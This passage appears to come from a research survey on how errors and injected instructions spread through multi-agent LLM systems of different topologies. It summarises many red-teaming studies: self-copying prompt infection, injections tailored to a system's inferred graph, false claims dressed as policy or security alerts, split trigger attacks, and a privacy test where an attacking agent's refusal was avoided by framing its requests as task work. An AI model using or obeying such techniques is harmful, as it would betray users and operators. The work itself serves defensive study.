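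A model of one-way dependencies usually fits better. Niu, Azhar and colleagues (2026) applied one to the 2,030 software packages of Bioconductor in *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability*. In their model, a package fails once it loses a chosen share of its inputs. Under the strictest setting, where every input is essential, cutting a single link between two packages made 442 packages fail. Fewer packages failed when one input could substitute for another.

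Substitutes can help agents in the same way. If an agent needs four services that each work 99 percent of the time, and their outages are independent, all four are available 96 percent of the time. Giving each service an equally reliable and independent backup raises this to 99.96 percent. Two search tools that run on the same cloud server wouldn't provide that benefit, because one outage would take out both.

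### One model behind every agent

Agents that share a base model can fail together in two ways. If the provider has an outage, every agent stops. If the model has a weakness, the agents keep running but make the same mistake on the same input, which is the monoculture collapse that Reid and colleagues describe.

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 percent of injected instructions. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 percent of injections. If they all miss the same ones, that figure is 10 percent. Testing each reviewer separately gives 10 percent in both cases, so it doesn't show whether three reviewers catch more than one would.

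In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, prove a version of this for large groups. Each agent's harm has an independent part and a part caused by a shock that hits all the agents. As the group grows, the independent part averages out but the shared part doesn't. For example, suppose a shared fault occurs in 1 percent of episodes and costs one unit per agent. The average loss over the worst 5 percent of episodes is then 0.2 units per agent, no matter how many agents there are. If each agent ran the same 1 percent risk independently, that average would approach 0.01 as the group grew.

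Measured systems fall somewhere between identical and independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues that tested programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The paper also cites evidence that errors are more correlated among more capable models, and that a model judging others favours those similar to itself. In an agent system, a reviewer would therefore be most lenient when it shares the writer's faults.

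Buying models from several companies therefore helps less than the number of companies suggests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models from different providers chose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. One possible reason is distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that distillation can pass a large model's exploitable defects on to the models that learn from it, and that current robustness tests can't show whether a group of models shares such defects.

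*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents use different methods to build portfolios, and a chief agent oversees them. If the agents all run on one model, correlated errors could turn the apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". Each agent calls a conventional optimisation program, which limits the problem because those calculations don't depend on the language model. The risk is mainly in the agents' judgements of each other's work.

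A shared weakness can also make contagion worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agents with the same blind spots are less able to correct an error another agent sends them. In the earlier models, this means a higher transmission probability β on every edge. Running agents on different models should reduce β, but Nagaraj and Lee show that it can't remove all joint risk. If agents rely on each other more when conditions get worse, they can fail together even when each runs a different model and faces separate shocks.

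Repairing the source helps to tell these failures apart. Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, describes code changes that all fail their tests because of one broken module. Fixing the module fixes them all. But if an agent has rewritten its own code to match the faulty behaviour, the fault survives the repair and can spread further. Similarly, restoring a credential service should let the agents that depend on it work again, but deleting a poisoned webpage won't remove the instruction from agents that have already copied it.

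### How well the model fits agent systems

No published study appears to have applied Buldyrev and colleagues' model to language-model agents. Nagaraj and Lee come closest, but they treat shared tools and credentials as edges in a single dependency graph, along which compromise spreads as in an epidemic. Their numerical values are illustrative. *The CASE Framework* (2026) uses the same branch of mathematics only qualitatively, to argue for dividing agents into isolated cells and keeping a map of their dependencies. Xing and Lin list such mapping across layers as an open research problem.

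The mathematics also requires far more nodes than most tested agent systems have. The threshold is sharp only in an infinitely large network. In a finite one, the transition spreads over a range of initial losses whose width shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of nodes. The range is about one percentage point wide for 10,000 nodes but 38 points wide for seven, about as large as the 39 percent threshold itself. For seven agents, listing each possible failure and tracing what stops as a result is easier and more accurate.

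Some collections of agents are large enough for threshold models to be worth trying. Russo mentions an incident in July 2026 that involved about 1,200 agents. He also analysed 33,105 code changes by agents in 2,731 repositories, linking two changes if they were open at the same time and modified the same file. Thirteen repositories contained 42.5 percent of the changes, and under his model a fault in any of the thirteen could keep spreading even if it crossed fewer than one link in twenty. But the links show only where a fault could spread, and Russo did not measure how often one did. His model also describes a single network, with no dependency links to a second.

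A bigger problem is how the interdependent-network model defines failure. Artime and colleagues trace this branch of network theory to the assumption that a system must be globally connected to work at all. That assumption doesn't always hold for agents, since a worker that loses contact with the others may still finish its task correctly. More importantly, all the agents in a fully connected system can be wrong. In five of Xie and colleagues' six frameworks, every agent adopted the outdated notice, but no agent had stopped and no channel had broken, so under the model those systems had not failed.

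Adding channels between agents helps coupled networks withstand outages in this model, but it also makes it easier for an injected instruction to spread when a single contact is enough to pass it on. Doubling the average number of links per node from four to eight raises the loss that two coupled random networks can withstand from 39 to 69 percent. In an epidemic model, the same change roughly doubles the spectral radius of a large random network, which roughly halves the transmission probability needed for an injected instruction to spread.

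## Entry at the hub, at a leaf or near the final decision

An attacker who can choose which agent to corrupt can do far more damage than one who corrupts an agent at random. The difference depends on the topology and on whether the attacker wants to corrupt other agents or change the system's final answer.

### Accidents and attacks

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. Nodes in one network had similar numbers of links, while the other had a few hubs with very many links and most of its nodes had few. They removed nodes either at random or in order from most to least connected, and measured the average length of the shortest route between the remaining nodes.

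In the hub-heavy network, removing 5 percent of nodes at random left this average unchanged, because a randomly chosen node nearly always has few connections. Removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled it. In the more even network, the choice of nodes hardly mattered. Targeted removal of about 18 percent of nodes broke the hub-heavy network into disconnected pieces, compared with 28 percent for the even network and 3 percent for a map of the internet from that period.

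A corrupted hub, unlike a removed one, keeps all its links and can spread the content through them. Albert and colleagues also drew two networks of 130 nodes that give a better idea of this danger. The five best-connected nodes and their direct neighbours made up 27 percent of the network with evenly spread links, but more than 60 percent of the hub-heavy one.

### The head start from a good position

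The matrix that multiplies a small infection each round, $(1-\delta)I+\beta A$, also gives a measure of position. If every edge is two-way, any starting state is a sum of the eigenvectors of $A$, each of which grows at its own rate. The principal eigenvector $\mathbf{u}$, which belongs to the largest eigenvalue ρ, grows fastest. If the infection starts at agent $v$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$, then after enough rounds

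$$\mathbf{s}(t)\approx\varepsilon\,(1-\delta+\beta\rho)^t\,u_v\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1 and $u_v$ is its entry for agent $v$. Only $u_v$ depends on where the infection started, so an agent with twice the weight produces an early infection twice as large.

In the seven-agent star, let the hub's weight be $h$ and each leaf's be $l$. A leaf's only neighbour is the hub, so $A\mathbf{u}=\rho\mathbf{u}$ requires $\rho l=h$. The hub's weight is therefore ρ = √6, or 2.45, times a leaf's. The same calculation for the other graphs gives:

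| Topology | Best-placed agents | Weight relative to the worst-placed agent |
| - | - | - |
| Chain | the middle one | 2.61 |
| Star | the hub | 2.45 |
| Tree | the root and both managers | 2.00 |
| Full mesh | all equal | 1.00 |

The tree's root has two neighbours and each manager has three, but their weights are equal because the root's neighbours are better connected. Position matters more in the two-way chain than in the star, which is also a little surprising.

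A good entry point gives an infection a head start but does not change its growth rate or the epidemic threshold. With β and δ both at 0.2, an infection in the star grows by 29 percent per round, so starting at the hub puts it about three and a half rounds ahead of one that starts at a leaf. In a one-way pipeline, ρ is 0 and this measure is uninformative, so one has to count the agents downstream of the entry point instead.

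### A larger gap than the formula predicts

Xie and colleagues use the same eigenvector argument to identify the most dangerous entry point. They tested it in two star frameworks by planting an error in the standing instructions of either the hub or a worker. An error planted in the hub infected 100 percent of the system in both frameworks, while one planted in a worker infected 15.9 percent in CrewAI and 9.7 percent in LangGraph. The hub was therefore 6.3 times as effective as a worker in CrewAI and 10.3 times as effective in LangGraph. Each star had only four agents, and the formula predicts a ratio of √3, or 1.73, for that size.

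The gap must arise because the workers spread the infection so little. Saturation can't explain it. The formula assumes a small infection, but a hub that has already infected every agent has none left to infect, so saturation should make the measured ratio smaller.

The workers' figures are below 25 percent, the share that would be infected if the error had stayed with the one agent in four where it was planted. If the figures are average shares of infected agents, as in the same paper's coverage measurements, then the worker with the planted error adopted it in at most 39 percent of LangGraph runs and 64 percent of CrewAI runs. One possible reason is that LangGraph's supervisor activates one worker at a time, and a worker that never gets a turn produces no output that could infect others. Part of the hub's advantage may therefore come from controlling which agents get a turn.

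Another likely reason is that messages carry different authority in each direction. A supervisor sends instructions and a worker sends reports. Suppose a worker adopts content from the hub with probability $\beta_{\text{down}}$ and the hub adopts content from a worker with probability $\beta_{\text{up}}$. For a star with $m$ workers, the ratio becomes

$$\sqrt{m\,\frac{\beta_{\text{down}}}{\beta_{\text{up}}}}.$$

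To match the measured ratios, $\beta_{\text{down}}$ would have to be about 13 times as large as $\beta_{\text{up}}$ in CrewAI and 35 times as large in LangGraph. In LangGraph, if workers adopted 90 percent of what the supervisor sent them, the supervisor would adopt only about 2.5 percent of what a worker sent back. These figures are rough because the linear formula no longer holds once every agent is infected, and they assume that this asymmetry alone produces the measured ratios.

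The gap was much smaller in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), which placed an attacker among six agents and measured success after ten rounds. Averaged over six model families and several kinds of defender, the attack success rate was 65 percent from the star's hub and 24 percent from a leaf. The ratio is 2.7, not far from the √5 (about 2.24) that the formula gives for early spread in a six-agent star.

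In a fully connected group, or mesh, the attacker succeeded 33 percent of the time. An attacker placed at random in the star would land on the hub one time in six and succeed about 31 percent of the time overall. The star was therefore about as vulnerable as the mesh to a random attacker, and much more vulnerable only when the attacker could choose the hub. Albert and colleagues found a similar pattern for removing nodes.

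Outside attackers can't always choose which agent they reach first. Text on a webpage usually enters through whichever agent browses the web, and in a star that is often a worker. Xie and colleagues planted an error in the supervisor's standing instructions, so they tested what happens after an attacker has already reached the supervisor.

The spread of accidental mistakes also depends on where they start. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that, in networks of agents running Gemini-3.5-Flash, hallucinations from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those from peripheral agents often stayed contained. Central agents also spread true information more effectively, so a reliable hub is an advantage.

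*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked a planted goal through files that agents shared, and found that an agent's place in the network determined when it was exposed to the goal but not whether it adopted it.

### A filter that becomes a broadcaster

A hub can protect the leaves from each other and still be the agent that does the most damage if corrupted. Xie and colleagues describe the LangGraph supervisor as a cut-set, meaning that every route between two workers passes through it. If the supervisor accepts a worker's message, the other workers receive the content from the agent whose instructions they are supposed to follow.

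Threshold adoption makes the contrast sharper, as in the seven-agent star at φ = 0.3. Cachero (2026), in *Compounding Vulnerability*, measured both effects in simulated networks of 2,000 nodes, with four links per node on average and a few large hubs. A node adopted the content when at least 22 percent of its neighbours had. Cachero then changed only the best-connected 10 percent of nodes:

| Change to the hubs | Average share of nodes that adopted |
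| - | - |
| None | 0.28% |
| One corrupted neighbour is enough | 96.5% |
| Half the neighbours must be corrupted | 0.26% |
| Removed from the network | 18.7% |

Removing the hubs made cascades larger because the hubs no longer filtered them, but the loss of the hubs' links limited how far they spread. Making the hubs gullible removed the filter but kept the links, and the result was about five times as bad. Making the hubs more sceptical than the other nodes brought almost no improvement, since they were already blocking nearly everything.

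The filter matters only in a narrow range of thresholds, roughly 0.20 to 0.25 in these networks. At 0.10, hubs adopt so easily that they mostly help the content spread, and removing them cut the average cascade from 90 to 43 percent. Above 0.25, cascades were tiny with or without hubs. Unlike Cachero's fixed threshold, a supervisor's threshold can vary, since a model that rejects one claim from a worker may accept another that sounds more official. Still, the simulation shows why a supervisor is an obvious place for a check, and why a supervisor that stops checking can let content spread further than it would with no supervisor.

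### Committed minorities in a naming game

The largest study of position so far concerns agents that never change their minds. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations playing the naming game. In each interaction, two linked agents each choose one of two words and score if the words match. Agents remember their last five interactions. They are not rewarded for agreeing as a population, but they usually end up agreeing.

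The simulations used a table of probabilities instead of calling a language model at every step. The probabilities came from earlier work, in which Flint and colleagues described possible memories to Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 and recorded how likely each model was to choose each word. A table is practical because there are at most 1,365 such memories. It made it possible to simulate 10,000 agents hundreds of times for each of eleven word pairs, such as "old" and "young".

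To test an attack, Passaro and colleagues started the population in full agreement on one word and added committed agents that always used the other. The critical share is the smallest committed share that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. These are the medians over all four models, all word pairs and both directions of change:

| Position of the committed agents | Network with large hubs | More even network |
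| - | - | - |
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the network with large hubs, the attacker needed about 260 agents at the hubs, 1,600 at random positions or 3,490 at the edges to overturn a convention. The average shares of agents needed were higher, at 9, 21 and 37 percent respectively, because a few conventions were almost impossible to overturn.

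Nearly all of this difference seems to come from how many conversations the committed agents take part in. Each interaction uses a random link, so an agent with ten times as many links takes part ten times as often. The top 2.5 percent of agents average about 55 links each, against 8.6 for the whole network, so they account for about 16 percent of all link ends. A random 16 percent of agents also account for about 16 percent, and the least-connected 35 percent, with about four links each, account for 16 or 17 percent. In the more even network, the same calculation gives about 13 percent for all three positions. So in each network, the convention typically fell once committed agents made up a certain share of the participants in conversations, regardless of their position.

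The number of links is a better guide here than the eigenvector. A star's hub has six times as many links as a leaf but only 2.45 times the eigenvector weight. The eigenvector measures how a single infection multiplies through other agents. A committed agent also keeps repeating its word to everyone it meets, so its number of meetings matters more.

### Where the models disagree

In these tests, hubs were always at least as effective a position as random ones, and random positions were at least as effective as the edges of the network. But the choice of model and word could matter much more than position. For three of QwQ-32B's word pairs, overturning the convention in one direction required about 98 percent of agents, even when those agents filled the hubs first. For one of those pairs, overturning it in the opposite direction required fewer than 0.1 percent.

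Llama was the least stable. When the established word was the one its populations tended not to choose, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were often enough to overturn it, so their position had no measurable effect. In 15 conditions, all with Llama, the agreement collapsed without any committed agents.

The safest topology also varied by model. When committed agents were placed at random, the median share needed to overturn Phi-4's preferred words was 13 percent if every agent had four neighbours and 29 percent if every agent could meet every other. GPT-4o's preferred words showed a smaller rise, from 12 to 17 percent, while the share for Llama's fell from 31 to 24 percent. QwQ-32B's showed no clear trend. Dense contact made populations harder to overturn in five of the eight combinations of model and direction, which gives threshold models some support but does not establish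 a general rule.

Even without an attacker, the network changed the outcome in rare cases. For example, GPT-4o populations settled on "she" rather than "he" in at least 95 percent of runs when every agent was in contact with every other, but mostly settled on "he" when each agent had four neighbours.

This game differs greatly from agents at work. Neither word is correct, and the agents can't argue, check a source or notice that a colleague is behaving oddly. The models are old by current standards, and a table of probabilities leaves out any reasoning a newer model might do about why a partner keeps repeating itself. The attack also requires permanent control of hundreds of agents, whereas a typical injection starts with one message. The critical share counts every agent equally, however hard it is to corrupt. If hubs are six times as hard to compromise as ordinary agents, an attacker loses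 most of the advantage of targeting them.

### Other agents or the final answer

An agent with no readers can't infect anybody, but it may write the answer the user sees. In a one-way chain of seven agents that each read only the one before, with β at 0.9, the two kinds of influence run in opposite directions:

| Corrupted agent | Other agents corrupted, on average | Chance that the last agent is corrupted |
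| - | - | - |
| First | 4.2 | 53% |
| Fourth | 2.4 | 73% |
| Last | 0 | 100% |

In a star whose hub also writes the answer, the hub has the most influence of both kinds. A designer can't use a coverage measurement to work out which agent in a chain most needs protecting, because it counts every agent equally.

In several experiments, influence on the answer grew towards the end. In the *Corrupting Ties* chain, for example, later replacements generally changed more of the decisions that followed. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) measured how influence fades with distance in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*. Chains of three agents judged whether 32 Taiwanese officials should be recalled, on a scale from −1 to +1. The first agent also saw ten real social-media comments, mostly in favour of recall. The comments moved its judgement by 0.171, the second agent's by 0.105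 and the third's by 0.078, so 54 percent of the effect was gone after two handoffs.

The effect faded because each agent had the full evidence and could form its own view. When an agent received a judgement that differed from the one it would have reached alone, it changed that judgement 42 percent of the time, and on average moved it about a quarter of the way back to its own view. Later agents in a chain that see only a summary from the previous stage would have much less evidence for forming their own view. The shift also depended on which model read the comments, and was 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

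He, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* that the advantage of a late position depends on the task. They altered the messages reaching one GPT-4o agent to try to make the system give a specified wrong answer to biology questions. In a fully connected group of three built with AutoGen, the attack succeeded 44 percent of the time against the second speaker and 95 percent against the third. In a tree, it succeeded 41 percent of the time against a child and 67 percent against a parent. When the goal was to add an unwanted function to a program, the attack succeeded more than 96 percent of the time in all four positions. Agents are more likely to dispute a wrong answer than a harmless-looking extra function, which may be why having few agents left to speak helped the attack only when the goal was a wrong answer.

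The last agent isn't always the most influential, however. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Train Locally, Learn Together*, replaced agents running Qwen3-8B with a version of the model that had lost much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They then gave each system 159 such requests:

| System | Agent replaced | Harmful final answers |
| - | - | - |
| Chain | none | 17.6% |
| Chain | first, the solver | 42.8% |
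| Chain | second, the verifier | 19.5% |
| Chain | third, the corrector | 20.8% |
| Chain | last, the decider | 18.9% |
| Hierarchy | none | 19.5% |
| Hierarchy | one of three analysts | 22.6% to 27.0% |
| Hierarchy | final synthesiser | 52.8% |

Replacing the decider, which writes the final response, added only two harmful answers out of 159. Chen and colleagues ran each arrangement once, so the small differences mean little, but the solver's effect is too large to be chance. The solver plausibly matters more because it writes the substance of the answer and the others edit it. If the solver refuses, a compromised decider has no harmful material to pass on. In the hierarchy, the synthesiser acts last but also writes substance, because it combines three analyses into a new answer. The replaced agents were not trying to spread anything, and a decider that an attacker had instructed to rewrite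 the answer might have been far more dangerous.

Roles also mattered when He and colleagues tested complete software teams. In ChatDev, altering messages to the chief executive or chief product officer never worked, while altering those to the programmer worked 60 to 69 percent of the time. The programmer helps write the code, and ChatDev restricts what each earlier phase may produce. In MetaGPT, the engineer was the least effective target on two of the three sets of tasks, though the attack still succeeded at least 75 percent of the time.

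An attacker who corrupts a badly placed agent can fail both to spread the corruption and to disrupt the task. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), corrupting the robot listed first in a three-robot prompt contaminated each of the other two in 60 percent of runs, while corrupting the last contaminated neither. The team completed its task in four of five runs with the last robot corrupted, compared with two of five with no attack, apparently because the other robots did more to compensate. Five runs are too few to conclude that the corruption helped.

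An attacker can also succeed without changing the final answer. A worker that can send payments or delete files can do harm as soon as it obeys an injected instruction, even if it is a leaf and the supervisor later rejects everything it reports.

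## Injection tests on star, chain, tree and mesh systems

Researchers have tested how injected content spreads by planting an instruction or a false claim at one point in an agent system and looking for its effect at another. The attacks' success rates range from almost zero to 100 percent. Much of this variation comes from the wording of the planted text and the attacker's knowledge of the graph. Changing only the topology usually has a smaller effect.

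### Instructions that copy themselves

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, planted an instruction in emails, PDFs and webpages that the first agent in a pipeline had to read. Later agents, such as a strategist, a summariser and a writer, saw only what other agents passed on. An agent that obeyed the instruction also copied it into its own output. The tests paired 120 user requests with three kinds of attack (scams, malware and manipulated content) and ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. An attack succeeded if the last agent produced the malicious output without revealing the instruction behind it. A fourth kind of attack, data theft, required at least three agents with different tools to cooperate.

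In one version of the pipeline, every agent saw the full message history. In the other, each agent saw only part of what its predecessors had written, so a single agent that failed to copy the instruction could stop it. The attack succeeded about 20 percent less often in the second version. This modest drop suggests that most agents relayed the instruction.

Lee and Tiwari also tested an instruction that did not copy itself. With partial histories, it rarely got past the second agent. With full histories, copying mattered less, and for GPT-4o it raised success by only 14 percent. In data theft with more than three agents, the version without copying did about 8 percent better, probably because copying gave each agent one more thing to get wrong. Full histories in effect add forward edges to a plain chain, so an instruction can skip the agents in between.

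The attack succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o was better at recognising it. When the attack failed, GPT-4o had ignored the self-copying instruction in 66 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for GPT-3.5. The attack succeeded less often against GPT-3.5 because that model often copied the instruction incompletely, did nothing or produced an error. A more capable model can therefore have a higher transmission probability β because it makes fewer mistakes when it copies.

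A second experiment had no fixed topology. Between 10 and 50 GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs, and one of them carried the instruction from the start. The instruction reached every agent after 4.7 turns in a group of 10 and after about 11 turns, a little over twice as long, in a group of 50. The attack also made agents rate the instruction as an important memory, so they retrieved it in later conversations. When Lee and Tiwari left this part out, the number of infected agents quickly fell to zero. The contact pattern and the model were the same, so the two versions seem to fall on opposite sides of the epidemic threshold. Since an agent recovers when it stops retrieving the instruction, the importance rating probably worked mainly by lowering the recovery rate δ.

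*NetSafe*, a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues, compared topologies directly. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found dense networks easier to corrupt, networks safer when the attacker was farther on average from the other agents, and stars strongly degraded under attack. According to *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), the study combined measures of the graph with measures of how far task performance fell after an attack. It also examined how agents accept and amplify misinformation that one of them hallucinated.

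The effects of density and distance are hard to separate because adding edges shortens routes. The star helps separate them because it has few edges but short routes. In the seven-agent examples, the average distance between two agents is 1 step in the full mesh, 1.7 in the star, 2.3 in the tree and 2.7 in the chain. Ranking the four topologies by epidemic threshold gives the same order of risk.

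### Reaching an agent with no outside contact

Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, tested whether text on a webpage or in a code repository could control an agent deep inside a system. The target agent could edit files and run commands, but it took messages only from other agents. The researchers built systems in five topologies with three frameworks (Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL) and ran them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The tree, chain and ring had seven agents, while the star and mesh had ten. An attack succeeded if the target carried out the planted instruction, which was either harmful, such as deleting a file, or harmless but irrelevant to the task. The researchers ran each of the 180 configurations 50 times.

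They first tried two existing attacks that had succeeded against single agents up to 77 percent of the time. Neither caused a single harmful action in the multi-agent systems. In LangManus, for example, the planted text affected the agent that browsed the web, but the instruction didn't reach the agents downstream. (The comparison is uneven, because clicking on a malicious pop-up was enough to count as success against a single agent.)

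Liang and colleagues then adapted the planted text to a route through the system. They inferred the graph from the system's answers to ordinary users, with an average accuracy score of 0.94 out of 1, so keeping the topology secret offered little protection. These are the success rates of the adapted attack, averaged over models and frameworks:

| Topology | Harmless instruction | Harmful instruction |
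| - | - | - |
| Star | 67% | 61% |
| Tree | 65% | 57% |
| Ring | 61% | 53% |
| Chain | 59% | 49% |
| Mesh | 55% | 48% |

Averaged over both kinds of instruction, the attack's success rate differed by 13 percentage points between the star and the mesh. It varied slightly more between models, from 50 percent for GPT-4o to 66 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Knowledge of the graph made a much larger difference. When the attack spread the text in every direction without using the graph, its success rate with the harmless instruction on GPT-4o fell from 53 to 17 percent. The star was still the most vulnerable topology and the mesh the least, but they differed by only about 3 points.

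Liang and colleagues attribute the ranking to hubs, which relay an instruction with little loss, whereas chains and meshes give agents more opportunities to rephrase or filter it. However, the wiring gives some reason for caution about the labels. In their mesh, the entry agent had only one neighbour, and the planned route to the target was six steps long, the same as in the chain. Their star evidently had extra edges, because replacing the planned route with the shortest one reduced success from 64 to 46 percent, and a plain star has only one route between two leaves.

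In the mesh, the shortest route had three steps and succeeded 25 percent of the time, while the planned six-step route succeeded 51 percent of the time. If each step were an independent chance of failure, the longer route should have done worse. Liang and colleagues explain the result by accumulation, as several agents repeat the content over several rounds. In their model, the exposure of agent $i$ depends on the average contamination $T_j$ of its sources:

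$$I_i=\left(\frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j}T_j\right)^p,$$

where $k_i$ is the number of sources and $p$ is between 1 and 1.4. With $p=1.4$, one fully contaminated source gives an exposure of 1 if it is the agent's only source, 0.38 if it is one of two and 0.08 if it is one of six. Clean sources count against the instruction, as in Watts's threshold rule, but there is no sharp cutoff. A longer route can then be better for the attacker because it contaminates more of the target's sources on the way.

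### Copied, paraphrased or stripped out

Liang and colleagues measured how much of an instruction survived by comparing the meaning of each agent's output with the original text, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. They ran these tests on Magentic-One with GPT-4o, and the first agent sent the instruction in every direction. The average similarity across all agents was 0.93 in the chain and ring, 0.82 in the mesh, 0.51 in the tree and 0.48 in the star. In the chain, similarity fell only from 0.98 at the first agent to 0.90 at the seventh.

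Ranking the topologies by how well they preserved the text almost reverses their ranking by attack success. The chain preserved the text best, but unplanned attacks on it with the same framework and model succeeded only 16 percent of the time with a harmless instruction and 4 percent with a harmful one. Text can evidently arrive almost intact without the last agent obeying it. An agent can also get a high similarity score by quoting the instruction, even if it does so to reject it.

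Many of the adapted attacks that failed did so at the first agent. That agent passed on the instruction in 76 percent of runs on average, and the whole attack on the chain succeeded in 54 percent. If the six remaining steps were equally difficult, each succeeded about 95 percent of the time.

Newer models would probably change the first step most. However, OpenAI's results for GPT‑5.6 Sol do not show how often the model obeys an instruction that another agent relays. The rates in these older tests are a poor guide to current systems, but the distinction between an injection entering a system and spreading through it still matters.

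Liang and colleagues also attacked the existing applications GPT-Researcher, a research assistant with 8 agents, and TradingAgents, a trading system with 12. They allowed up to ten rounds of rewriting for each attack and succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios. In two of the failures, the system saved the contaminated output to a file that no agent read again. In the third, the planted text entered through a channel for technical stock indicators. The software converted it into a table of numbers, and this format did more to stop the attack than any agent's judgement because it left little room for an instruction.

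### The same claim with and without authority

In the tests so far, attackers adapted the text to the system. Xie and colleagues kept the false claim the same and changed how they presented it. They tested six frameworks, each with four agents, on data analysis, mathematics problems and science questions. They ran each combination of framework, task type and presentation 60 times with one injected message. They counted an attack as successful if the false claim ended up in the final product, so the results measure the system's answer rather than the share of agents that adopted the claim.

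A bare statement of the claim mostly failed. Its success rate was at most 12 percent in every combination except one, MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it was 47 percent. Presenting the same claim as official policy or as an urgent security matter changed the results dramatically. The ranges below cover the three types of task:

| Framework | Topology | Presented as policy | Presented as a security matter |
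| - | - | - | - |
| LangChain | chain | 85–97% | 100% |
| MetaGPT | chain | 98–100% | 77–97% |
| AutoGen | mesh | 95–100% | 98–100% |
| CAMEL | mesh | 100% | 98–100% |
| LangGraph | star | 100% | 98–100% |
| CrewAI | star | 32–52% | 33–47% |

In most of these systems, changing how the claim was presented raised its success rate by 80 points or more with the same agents and the same graph. In the cascade models, that corresponds to a higher β. It also shows why the effect of topology is hard to see here, since the outcome is the same in every graph when agents reject or accept nearly everything. Topology matters most when agents are between those extremes.

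The two stars differ far more from each other than the chains differ from the meshes. Xie and colleagues think this is because the frameworks route and coordinate work differently, which a topology label doesn't capture. CrewAI's manager collects and checks the workers' output before giving the next directive, so it may have had more opportunities to drop the claim.

Xie and colleagues' outdated notice spread without any official-sounding wording, but it was part of an agent's standing instructions. An injected message lacks this advantage and seems to need wording that makes it look like a legitimate part of the job.

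The evidence is less clear on how much agents trust a message simply because another agent sent it. Liang and colleagues conclude from their successful attacks that agents accept what upstream agents write without checking it. Yet in Paul and Nandy's six-agent system, messages between agents were less effective than tool results. Messages that imitated the format of system instructions succeeded 34 percent of the time, and other poisoned responses 36 percent. With 50 attempts at each, that difference is negligible, so this format gave no visible advantage. However, Paul and Nandy reworked failed attempts, which may have removed the weak ones that official wording helps.

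A relay can also change where an instruction appears to come from. If a web-browsing agent reports that a page contains an instruction, the next agent can see the source. If the browsing agent summarises the instruction as a recommended next step, the source is lost and the instruction looks like the browsing agent's own conclusion. Paraphrasing can therefore weaken the wording of an injection while making it more credible. The similarity scores of Liang and colleagues measure the change in wording but not the change in credibility.

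### An attack in two halves

An injection can arrive in separate pieces. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) put a trigger in the user's request and a hidden addition in the prompt of one remote agent, such as one supplied by another company. A client agent split the request into parts and sent each part to a remote agent. The attack could work only if the part with the trigger reached the compromised agent. The researchers counted the attack as successful if that agent's output contained a reserved marker, even if it caused no harm.

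The researchers compared a star, a chain and a directed acyclic graph, in which messages can branch and merge but never return to an earlier agent. They drew the agents from a pool of 20 roles and ran 50 episodes for each configuration. Before they optimised the attack, the results were:

| Model | Star | Chain | Directed acyclic graph |
| - | - | - | - |
| Gemma 2B | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 40% | 10% |
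| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 40% | 40% |

No topology was consistently the safest. In a later comparison over three levels of routing bias, the average attack success rate was 50 percent in the star, 52 percent in the chain and 57 percent in the acyclic graph. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found that the ranking also varies between benchmarks when a malicious user asks for harm directly.

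Routing bias is the extra probability that a part of the request goes to the compromised agent because that part contains the trigger. Raising the bias from 0 to 0.8 increased the attack's success rate on GPT-5-mini from 22 to 73 percent, while either half of the attack alone worked at most 5 percent of the time. Much of this increase follows from the experiment's design, because Arif and colleagues simulated the routing with a formula that adds the bias directly to the chance of reaching the compromised agent. The formula has no term for topology, which may be why the three averages are so close.

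This attack also involves no contagion. One agent is compromised from the start, and the others don't have to adopt or repeat anything. Success depends on whether two pieces of text end up together, so the graph matters because it determines which requests can reach which agents. An epidemic threshold wouldn't measure this risk, and a test that plants either piece alone would make the system look safe.

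### Private data moving outwards

Liu and colleagues studied how private data reaches an attacking agent, rather than how instructions spread from one. They gave one agent a synthetic document with private details, such as names, dates and identification numbers, and had another agent try to obtain them. The rest of the group worked normally on a shared task that did not require the details. Groups of four to six agents exchanged messages over two-way edges for up to ten rounds, using Llama 3.1 70B or DeepSeek-V3.1. The leak rate was the share of 104 private details that appeared word for word in the attacking agent's messages.

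In pilot runs, the attacking agent often refused when its prompt openly told it to steal data, even though the prompt said the data was synthetic. The main experiments instead presented the agent's questions as necessary for the task. Like Xie and colleagues' false claims, the attack depended on looking like ordinary work.

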